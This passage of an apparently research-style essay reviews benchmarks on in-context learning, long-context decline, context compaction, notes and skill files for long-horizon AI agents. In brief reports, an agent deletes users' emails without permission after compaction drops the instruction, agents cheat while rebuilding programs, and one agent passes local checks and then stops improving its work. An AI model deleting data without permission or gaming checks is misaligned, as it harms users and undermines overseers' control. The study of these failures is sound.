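Comparing the frozen model's one-line programs with the trained model's repairs to real software doesn't show that weights can learn what a context window cannot, because the two experiments used different tests and very different amounts of teaching. The frozen model had a hundred attempts at each short, self-contained function, while the trained model's score counts a single attempt at a job of many steps inside a large program. The frozen model saw a few example functions, while the other trained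 on a huge set of demonstrations from outside, in sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. That is twice the context window that Featherless lists for the finished model, so the same lessons would not have fit in the window.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a model of talkie's size, with background knowledge that ends in 1930, can learn to repair modern software when its weights are updated. The frozen model's failure must therefore be at least partly due to how it was taught. A fair test would take two copies of the model and the same manual and exercises, put the material in one copy's context, train the other copy on it, and then give both the same new problems.

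### Tencent's test of learning from context

Leading models have trained on nearly everything, so Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench from material that the models had probably seen little of. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some specialists invented material, such as a legal system for a fictional country, complete with precedents. Others altered real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, or picked obscure and recent documents that training data would barely cover. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and contain everything a model needs, so a model cannot fail because it searched poorly.

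Ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. Without the contexts, the score dropped below 1 percent.

| Kind of context | Example of a task | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional country's laws | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule systems | Construct a proof in an unfamiliar formalism | 23.7% | 17.3% |
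| Procedures | Diagnose a fault using a new product manual | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data and simulations | Work out how electrons move in a magnetic field from measurements | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that models find it harder to infer laws from evidence than to apply stated laws. Lepori and colleagues' hidden-grid experiment also suggests this. But the row combines several kinds of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8 percent of those with observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11 percent of the tasks in simulated environments. The low average is therefore weak evidence about whether the plasma agent could learn from experiments it designs itself. The results on the mathematical tasks, which most resemble the four papers, are more discouraging, since most models solved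 fewer than 15 percent of them.

More reasoning did not help much. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent when it was set to reason at greater length, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing on several kinds of task. This is weak evidence against the idea that models can come to understand new concepts by writing out their reasoning, because the lower setting already allows some reasoning and many of the errors had little to do with concepts.

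### What an unsolved task means

A task on Tencent's CL-bench counts as solved only if the answer meets all of the task's requirements. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, each written as a yes-or-no question, and GPT-5.1 grades the answers. If an answer had an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, it would have a 42 percent chance of meeting them all. With a 92 percent chance for each, that falls to 24 percent, so a model could score 24 percent on the benchmark while meeting 92 percent of the requirements.

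Strict grading makes sense for some of the work. In one task, the context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, which doesn't exist. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory airspace request, which made the flight plan illegal, and didn't specify which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four requirements, but half marks would be too generous for a plan with those faults.

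In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting met 76 percent of the individual requirements and solved 22.55 percent of the tasks. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have solved about 1 percent of the tasks, so the errors must be concentrated in some answers.

Of the requirements, 55.4 percent concern local rules about an answer's form or the checks it must include. Only 22.6 percent clearly concern facts, and the rest were ambiguous. In one example, a model looks for anomalies in a stream of events. The context requires the log to include a warning with exact wording when an event number is missing, so a model that finds the gap but reports it in its own words fails. The user's request doesn't indicate about three-quarters of these local rules, but nearly all of them can be found in the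 context.

Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near-misses, which their figures only partly support. Of roughly 1,470 failed tasks, 281 missed only one requirement, and in three-quarters of those it was a local rule. But a model that misses 24 percent of all requirements and fails 1,470 tasks misses an average of about five per failed task, so many of those answers must have been wrong in more than their wording.

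The error analysis by Dou and colleagues also suggests that careless formatting does not explain all the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55 percent of its failures and misapplied something in 62 percent, and many failures involved both. Stronger models tended to ignore less, but they misapplied about as much as weaker ones. Some of that misapplication may be the failure of understanding that Byrnes predicts, and some may be slips in using a rule the model had understood, but the category does not distinguish between the two.

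The scores of under 1 percent without the contexts show that the answers depend on the new material, but not that the material contains new concepts. Nobody can apply a fictional country's laws without reading them, but a model that already knows what a precedent is needs only the information in them. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new while the model supplies its own reasoning. *CL-bench*, a description of the test by the research group Epoch AI, refers to genuinely new knowledge, which could mean a new fact or a new way of thinking. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test that includes images, at least has separate levels for finding evidence in the context, applying new information and learning new knowledge.

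Tencent's follow-up, *CL-bench Life* (2026), gives another reason to doubt that unfamiliar concepts explain the low scores. It uses contexts from daily life, such as messy group chats and fragmentary records of what someone did. The best of ten models solved 19.3 percent of these tasks, and the average was 13.8 percent. Keeping track of scattered details seems to be hard for models even when every concept is familiar.

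Newer models have made modest progress on both tests. A September 2026 comparison in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) puts Tencent's Hy4-preview first on CL-bench with 27.6 percent, followed by the Chinese model Kimi-K3 with 27.0 percent. On the daily-life version, they scored 21.5 and 20.0 percent. The comparison includes no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best current models may score higher.

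### Teaching models to use the context better

If models mostly overlook rules in their context, making them write the rules down first should help. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the context and list every condition that an acceptable answer must meet. The model then drafted an answer using the list, checked the draft against each condition and fixed the errors it found. This raised the score from 22.55 to 28.14 percent. None of twelve other methods, including several for retrieving relevant passages, raised it by even one percentage point.

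The gain came from the lists themselves. When the researchers gave the model lists from other tasks, it did worse than with no list, and when it spent the same computation on general self-criticism instead, the improvement disappeared. This gives a little support to the commenter who thought models could write text that makes their context easier to use. The lists covered 94 percent of the local rules that the examiners checked, so the model could evidently find the rules when told to look. But it still failed 72 percent of the tasks, so writing the rules out was far from enough to make it follow them and get everything else right.

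In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a frozen model study by setting itself exercises. One copy of the model reads the context and writes problems, a second tries to solve them, and a third marks the answers. When the solver fails, other copies diagnose what it missed and add the lesson to its notes. When it succeeds too easily, they improve the problem writer's notes so that the next round is harder. In the real test, the solver has its notes as well as the original context.

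After studying this way, GPT-5.1 solved 25.8 percent of the tasks on Tencent's CL-bench, up from 21.1 percent, and the older GPT-4.1 solved 16.5 percent, up from 11.1 percent. Too many rounds of study could do harm, because the problems tended to become more extreme and the notes filled up with advice about odd cases. Si and colleagues therefore kept the notes from every round, retested each version on a mix of easy and hard problems, and used the version that did best on both.

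The plasma agent might study its four papers in a similar way. The copy that marks the exercises has no answer key and can check answers only against its own reading of the same context, so if all the copies misread a definition in the same way, nothing in the procedure will correct them. The agent would have the same problem, but it can also run a program, and a failed simulation would expose some misunderstandings that a marker would miss.

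Developers can also train a model before any particular project to learn better from its context in general. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports an attempt with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. The researchers collected 3,515 public documents, including legal rulings, company filings and technical standards, and had another model change the names and numbers in them so that remembered facts would no longer give the right answers. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. After the rewrite, it scored close to zero without seeing the new version.

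The researchers then had a larger model write out its reasoning on questions about these documents, and kept only the questions it answered much better with the document than without it. Training the smaller model on about 9,600 examples of that reasoning raised its score on Tencent's CL-bench from 13.7 to 22.8 percent. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for each requirement met, raised the score to 24.6 percent, slightly above that of a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 16.9 percent, perhaps because a model that almost never gives a good answer has few successes to learn from.

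The commenter who replied to Byrnes had predicted roughly this sort of improvement, and that reinforcement learning would be inefficient at producing it. The training changed the weights once, and afterwards the frozen model made better use of documents it had never seen. But it may have learned mainly to follow instructions more closely. Its score on one test of instruction-following rose from 57.7 to 71.7 percent after training on the larger model's reasoning. The training questions also covered 16 of the 18 kinds of context in Tencent's test and had similar lists of requirements. The rewritten documents were also more familiar than a new field would be. The model had learned to read technical standards in its original training, and could still use that skill when a standard's names and numbers were changed.

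## How the context fails as a project grows longer

A three-week project could produce ten thousand times as much text as a typical task in Tencent's CL-bench. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. On average, an agent took 4.3 minutes to handle a request and called the model 8.8 times, or about twice a minute. Nearly every call lengthened the context, typically by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, because the harness added the model's output and tool results.

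At that pace, an agent working around the clock would add about 5.2 million tokens a day, or 108 million in three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's context window as one million tokens, so the harness would have to compact the history about 108 times. This is a rough estimate. An agent that spent two-thirds of its time waiting for simulations would need about 36 compactions, while a harness that compacted at 400,000 tokens would need about 270. Even 36 is far more than developers usually see, since only 9.7 percent of the recorded sessions included any compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions.

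### Using what is already in the window

Some problems begin before the context window is full. Older models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long text, a problem called "lost in the middle", but the best current models have largely overcome it. OpenAI's MRCR test puts eight nearly identical requests into a long conversation and asks the model to repeat its reply to one of them, such as the third. On conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74.0 percent, according to the software vendor CodingFleet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3 percent for the newer model of that name, and 100 percent on conversations half as long. The software developer Simon Willison said OpenAI may have beaten a long-standing problem.

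A model can find the right passage and still reason badly about it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and put filler between the information needed and the question. They also checked whether each model could recite the problem word for word. When the input was stretched to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

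The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues tried blank spaces instead. One prompt gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it could not find x3 because x2 was unknown. Accuracy also fell when the researchers blocked attention to the filler. The model could then attend only to the same words as in the short version, but the question was further from the evidence. The cause may therefore be how the network represents distance between tokens.

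These models are old, and the size of the effect varied greatly. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums and 7 points on school mathematics, whereas Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. The high MRCR scores don't show whether the effect has disappeared, because that test measures whether a model can find a reply and requires little reasoning about it. Du and colleagues found at least a partial remedy. They had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, short prompt, which raised its scores on another long-context test by up to 4 percent. The plasma agent could similarly open a fresh session with only the definitions it needs for one derivation.

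That works only if the agent can tell which definitions it needs, which gets harder when facts depend on one another. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, found that leading models recalled single facts perfectly with the context window up to 97.5 percent full, but answered only 31.6 percent of questions that required linking two facts. To name the maker of the sensor that failed on Tuesday, for example, a model must identify the sensor and then look up its maker. Each further link takes more layers or another written step of reasoning.

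GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of links between points, measures this in newer models. Agentpedia lists the scores Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. With a million tokens of input, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the points that linked directly to a given one. It scored 79.4 at following links outward through several steps, down from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens. On the same multi-step task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell further, from 85.9 to 68.1. The drop is getting smaller, but this harder task is closer to what the plasma agent has to do when a change in the device's geometry invalidates an assumption, along with a lemma and a formula that depend on it.

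### Errors that feed on themselves

An agent's history also contains its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied their effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The context held a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

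If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, and one error ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. The length at which its chance of success falls to s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of finishing without an error (s = 0.5), a model that gets 99 percent of steps right can do a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can do about 693. This is one reason small improvements in a model can let it do much longer projects. In the experiment, however, the models made more errors per turn as the task went on, so p was not constant.

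Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of past errors by giving models a record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so larger size had mostly removed the effect of length. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this. The researchers suggest that in-context learning itself is responsible. A model that picks up patterns from correct examples will also pick them up from wrong ones, so earlier errors make another error more likely.

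Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. GPT-5 could also add 2,176 numbers in a single response with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In their written working, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context window, and redoing a hundred additions takes little compute. But the plasma agent cannot repeat two weeks of derivations before every step. If it made a sign error on day four, it will keep using the result until a test exposes the mistake.

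### What compaction loses

Each compaction can lose details the project still needs. If each one independently keeps a given detail with probability q, that detail survives n compactions with probability qⁿ.

| Chance of surviving one compaction | Left after 10 | Left after 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 35% | about 1 in 90,000 |

To keep 90 percent of details through all 108 compactions, q, the share that survives each compaction, would have to be about 0.999. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 62.0 percent of general knowledge from a conversation survived three rounds of compaction, along with 36.3 percent of corrections to procedures and 31.5 percent of facts about particular events. Those figures imply much lower values of q, about 0.85, 0.71 and 0.68. At those rates, between 2 and 20 percent of details would survive ten compactions.

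The formula is too gloomy in one respect, because some details are much more durable than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from their behaviour and documentation, under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, so about 69 percent survived. If q had stayed at 0.69, less than 3 percent would have been left by the tenth compaction. In fact the tenth summary still contained about 36 percent. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. (The lost rules did not cause the cheating that the researchers saw, since it began before the first compaction.)

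When the context is compacted, the summary mostly keeps what the model needs for its next steps. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from users in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 percent of those describing features to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when they prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

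Zahn and Chana found that compaction destroyed 60 percent of facts and 54 percent of project constraints, after which models fell back on reasonable defaults without any sign of an error. In the plasma project, the reasonable default is the standard method that failed in the third week. An agent that lost the record of that failure might well choose that method again. The model may also omit details whose importance isn't obvious when it writes the summary. For example, a slight loss of energy in a test run might seem harmless on day five but turn out on day sixteen to explain why the new method is unstable.

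Compaction nevertheless had surprisingly little effect on the quality of the finished work. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild software and train small language models, and compacted the context at lengths ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every length. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. When reproducing papers, however, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. The experiment had only a few tasks, each run twice, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

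Their explanation is that these tasks hardly depend on the history. The goal stays fixed, and the agent's progress is in files that it can reopen after a compaction. A function that the summary omits is still in the program. Salle and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on an agent that used GPT-5 and compaction. The agent scored 70.5 on a search test in which a few documents contained the answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Most of the plasma project is probably like the search test, since the code, the test results and the four papers are all on disk. Its hardest part may be more like OOLONG-Pairs, if the agent can find the right redesign only by comparing dozens of failed runs.

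Better methods can reduce the losses. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90 percent of users' instructions by storing them separately from the summary. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summarizing summaries, which compounds the loss. At each compaction, it discards the previous compacted block and builds a new one from the current context by fixed rules, mainly by shortening long tool outputs. In its tests, an agent with this limited context could match or beat one with the full history, at lower cost.

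### Damage outside the window

Even an agent that remembered everything would have to build on its earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests this by having agents build programs in stages without telling them what later stages will require. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The tool must later support two more languages, then search by code structure, and finally support three further languages. If the agent designed the first version around Python alone, it may have to rewrite most of the program. The agent starts each stage with an empty context and only the files from the previous stage, so difficulty handling a long history cannot explain the results.

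None of the 15 models completed any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of the stages, or 28.1 percent excluding tests carried over from earlier stages. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated, rose in 77 percent of the runs. Human-written code in 473 open-source projects also eroded, but less often and more slowly. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline. The strict hidden tests, which a laboratory's agent would not normally face, partly explain the low pass rates but do not affect the erosion figures.

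*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents scored lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they started from a correct reference program, but the scoring could account for the whole gap. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 76.7 percent of programming rounds when it started from the reference program and scored 54.0 percent when it built on its own work. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 74.4 and 52.4 percent. The second score counts every round after a failure as lost and takes the best result from four attempts. Tasks average about nine rounds, so an agent with a constant 76.7 percent chance of solving each round would score about 33 percent with one attempt and about 69 percent with four independent ones. Attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same places, so the expected score lies between those two figures, as the actual 54.0 percent does.

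This makes the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues the better evidence that early design choices cause trouble later. If a hundred functions rely on the assumptions of the plasma agent's first method, the agent has to change those functions as well as understand the replacement method, whether it learned that method from its context or from new weights.

### Whether better models will be enough

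A context window that held everything and let the model use all of it equally well would remove both the need for compaction and the effects of length. It would not fix a badly designed program, and it would preserve the agent's errors along with its successes. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier turns reduced new mistakes in models that answered without reasoning. The right amount of history seems to depend on the agent. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger agents benefited from keeping more of it and weaker ones from heavier compression.

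There is still a good case for relying on better models. Scores on the longest MRCR conversations rose from below 40 percent to above 95 percent within about three model generations. Training models to reason removed the self-reinforcing errors in the running-sum task, and GPT-5.4 tolerated repeated compaction that hurt GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens. A project also doesn't need a window of 108 million tokens, because most of that text is program output that nobody will need again. OpenAI has added an option for GPT-6 Astra that keeps notes from one window to the next and leaves earlier windows searchable, so the model can still recover details missing from the notes.

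This matters for learning a new field as well as for keeping track of facts. Four papers might come to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the window, and the harness could keep them in context permanently. Compaction could then lose only what the agent had worked out about them. But a searchable history helps only when the agent knows there is something to look for. If a simulation is unstable on day sixteen, the agent has no reason to search for a small loss of energy on day five unless it already understands the new mathematics well enough to suspect a connection.

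## Notes, retrieval and skill files as a substitute for learning

Notes saved to disk can keep what a summary leaves out, and they have no practical size limit. If an agent writes down what it learns each week and reads the relevant notes when it needs them, it can get better at a project while its weights stay frozen. To do this, it has to record an episode, extract a lesson from it, store the lesson, retrieve it later and apply it.

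### The memory cycle

Suppose on day nine the plasma agent runs its new method on a device whose wall has a sharp corner, and the simulated density turns negative, which is physically impossible. The method fails because it relies on a theorem in the second paper that holds only for smooth walls. The agent has to complete all five steps to benefit from this failure a week later.

The harness has to record the run. If it keeps only the last hundred lines of output and the first bad value appeared earlier, the evidence is lost. The agent then has to extract the lesson, which is hard while it is still learning the mathematics. Smaller time steps happen to delay the failure, so the agent may write "use smaller steps near the wall" and miss the theorem. In later sessions, it will read that advice with no indication that it was a guess.

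The notebook also has an entry from day seven recommending the method for walls of any shape. If the agent stores the new lesson without correcting the old one, a later session may follow either. Retrieval can also fail. On day sixteen the agent is adding an opening in the wall for a heating antenna. The opening has corners, but the instructions mention only heating, so a search returns notes about heating. Even if the right note is in its context window, the agent may decide the note is about a different device and not apply it.

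If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the agent would benefit from only 59 percent of its lessons.

The risks depend on what the agent stores. If it keeps a complete raw history of its earlier work, it doesn't have to extract lessons and can reinterpret the history once it understands more, but the history soon outgrows the context window. Summarised lessons take up far less room, but nobody can check them against the evidence once the history is gone. A playbook is an organised collection of advice that the system revises after each task, so new lessons should replace outdated ones.

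Some skill files include a program that the agent can run. The plasma agent could write a short script that inspects a device's geometry and stops the simulation if the wall has a corner. The script would apply the lesson even in a session where the agent had forgotten the theorem, as long as the agent remembered to run it.

### Full history against dedicated memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) compared several of these forms. This Berkeley-led benchmark, unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench, measures whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database with disguised column names. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and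 correct answers score higher when it uses fewer. After question 20, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

The other five series involve fixing bugs in two software projects, tracking radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods, estimating survival rates for a fictional disease, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Each has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only through experience.

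A high score could simply mean that the model was good at the task from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore also ran each agent as a stateless baseline, which means that it did every task with no trace of earlier ones. Their normalised gain is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average score with memory, r₀ the average score of the stateless baseline and r_max the highest possible average. An agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent.

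The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, was also the simplest and had a gain of 25.4 percent. The same model had a gain of 18.2 percent when it kept a notepad that it updated at every step. With GPT-5.4, full history had a gain of 20.1 percent. Mem0, a program that extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, matched that with 20.2 percent. ACE, which maintains a playbook and also used GPT-5.4, had a gain of only 8.6 percent and cost the most to run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history.

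Applying the formula to each series separately shows where Sonnet 4.6 lost ground with the notepad.

| Series | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71% | 75% |
| Database questions | 25% | 11% |
| Radio transmitters | 24% | 23% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 8% |
| Disease survival | 7% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% |

The evidence that notes are much worse than full history comes largely from poker, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the averages. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without memory, but only 115 with its notepad. The opponent's style changed four times during the series, so notes about one opponent could easily mislead the agent about the next. Without poker, the average gain is 30.0 percent with full history and 26.8 percent with notes.

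The agent estimated disease survival better with the notepad than without it, but its estimates were still worse than guessing the study's overall average for every group of patients.

Notes did have one advantage that matters for a redesign. Of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most over to new conditions. They measured this by the gain on the first task after a change, when an agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing, and gained mainly by repeating tasks of the same kind.

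### Early beliefs and unused notes

Agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed their answers were wrong. A memory system can make this worse, because a belief in the notes looks like an established fact in every later session. The plasma agent might spend a week adjusting step sizes because of one bad guess on day nine.

Some agents made the opposite mistake and overreacted to the latest result. After scoring 0.945 on one round of sales forecasts, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. When its score fell to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted that sales would grow about 16 percent a year, reaching 580. Each time, it gave the latest result more weight than everything it had seen about that market in earlier years.

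In the survival series, an agent failed to use relevant notes. Earlier studies had given it information about family history, mental tests and a protein. The fifteenth study measured none of these, so the agent concluded that the 28 patient groups defined by them belonged to another study. It gave all 28 the same estimate and scored close to zero. Better storage would not have helped, because the agent already had the information but didn't see that it applied.

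These series have at most 120 tasks each, which makes them much shorter than a three-week project, and the plasma agent's full history would not fit in its context window. Claude Code is a more realistic alternative because it keeps one conversation going and compacts it automatically. With Sonnet 4.6, it had an average gain of 23.9 percent, almost as high as with full history, and a gain of 43.6 percent on the database questions.

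### Five-level projects

The projects in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to professional work. The exam has 120 ladders, each with five assignments for someone in a particular job. In one, a company makes chips based on an old version of a public processor design called Ibex. The agent lists the bug fixes that the company has missed, measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fix to the old design, checks that the result is secure and writes a notice for customers. The later assignments reuse the list from the first.

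To pass a level, an agent had to satisfy every item on a hidden checklist. If it failed, the ladder ended and all remaining levels counted as failures. The models' weights were frozen, but the harnesses kept their notes and skill files from one ladder to the next. In the more generous of two settings, an agent that failed a level learned which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

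The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of levels and finished 23.3 percent of ladders. The second figure may suggest that the agent's work fell apart as the ladders went on, but a constant pass rate gives much the same result. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each level it reaches, it finishes a ladder with probability p⁵:

p⁵ = 0.233, so p ≈ 0.75

The expected share of levels passed is then

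(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5 ≈ (0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.31 + 0.23)/5 ≈ 0.45

This is close to the actual 47.7 percent. The real pass rates among ladders still in progress at each level were 86, 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent, with no steady rise or fall.

An agent with a steady pass rate could be learning just fast enough to keep up with the levels, which get harder. The average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. If all items were equally difficult and independent, the longer checklists alone would lower the pass rate from 86 to 74 percent. But an agent that learned nothing could also have a steady pass rate, because the ladders it is worst at end early, so the later levels are mostly from ladders that suit it. The agent's earlier files also stay in the workspace, so it could reuse the list of bug fixes without remembering how it made the list.

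The exam's designers say that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take another run, in which the same agent loses its memory before each ladder. That run would measure only what the agent carries from one ladder to the next. To measure what it learns within a ladder, they would have to erase its memory between levels but keep its files.

The strict pass rule also magnifies grading errors. The grader is an AI agent that agreed with human graders on 96.9 percent of checklist items. The average level has 27 items, so if its disagreements were independent, it would differ from human graders on at least one item in more than half of all levels. Many of those levels would have failed anyway, but some failures may be the grader's mistakes.

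The choice of harness clearly affects performance. Six models passed an average of 28.2 percent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. Each model's weights were the same in both, but the harnesses differ in too many ways besides memory to attribute the gap only to memory.

### Skill files

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files more directly. Its 100 tasks in each of five fields ran roughly from easy to hard, so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. A second version of the agent kept the same context and feedback but could not write skill files, and a third started each task afresh.

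Across two models and three of the fields (law, finance and healthcare), agents that started fresh averaged a reward of 0.469. Keeping the context and feedback raised the average to 0.585. Adding skill files gave 0.582, so the agents benefited from experience but gained nothing on average by turning it into files.

The effect of skill files differed by type of task, which the average does not show. On questions with one exact answer, skill files raised the score in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the sixth. On open-ended questions, agents without skill files did better in five of six. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly reports that learned skills helped with clear, repeatable workflows but could do harm on open-ended tasks. A file that records how the last problem was solved can push an agent towards the same solution when the next problem needs a different one.

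Some of the improvement may have little to do with skill in the ordinary sense. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32 percent correct to 86 percent once it could see earlier tasks and feedback. It probably learned more about the expected form of the answers than about medicine. Mathematics, the field closest to the plasma agent's problem, had the smallest average improvement of the five fields, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse there with experience than without it.

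Skill files did worse on longer jobs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a learned context policy on 46 long tasks that an agent carried out through the command line. The policy is a set of rules in the harness for what enters the context window, how long it stays there and what helper agents can see. All versions used the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

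| Set-up | Average reward | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0.417 | 8.57 million |
| With skill files | 0.370 | 9.61 million |
| With learned context policy | 0.448 | 7.52 million |
| With both | 0.419 | 9.69 million |

The agent opened a skill file in only 20 of the 44 runs that the researchers could inspect. When it did, the file sometimes distracted it from the larger job. On a task involving the database program DuckDB, the agent used a skill to pass some local checks and then stopped improving the final product. On another, involving the groundwater simulator MODFLOW, it followed all the instructions in a general-purpose skill file but handed in work that didn't meet other requirements of the task.

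The drop from 0.417 to 0.370 equals the reward from about two of the 46 tasks, so chance may explain some of it. The number of unopened files is stronger evidence of a problem, because a skill file can't help an agent that never reads it.

ContextEvo, the system that learned the context policy, started from failed runs. It reconstructed what the model could see at an important decision, edited that text and had the model decide again. If the model then chose better, the system treated this as evidence that the harness had hidden or buried something useful, and changed the rules. On tasks it had not learned from, the reward rose from 0.404 to 0.431. But the policy did not carry over to software repair, where Li and colleagues applied it unchanged and scores fell for both models they tried. A plasma project would need its own policy, and the agent would need enough completed runs to learn one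 from.

### What notes can supply

Notes and retrieval are good at supplying information. On the database questions, GPT-5.4's gain was 36 percent with Mem0 and 24 percent with its full history. A fact such as the meaning of "vrf" fits in one line, stays true until the database changes and is easy to find when a question mentions verified purchases.

External memory can also supply procedures made of familiar parts. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated home. An agent first practised two simple chores, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempted a longer job that combined actions from several kinds of chore. Averaged over eight combinations of model and harness, the success rate on the longer jobs was 8 percent without practice. It rose to 35 percent when the agent could see a full record of its practice, and to 30 percent when it had only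 its own written summary. Neither form was consistently better, and practising more chores did not consistently improve the results further.

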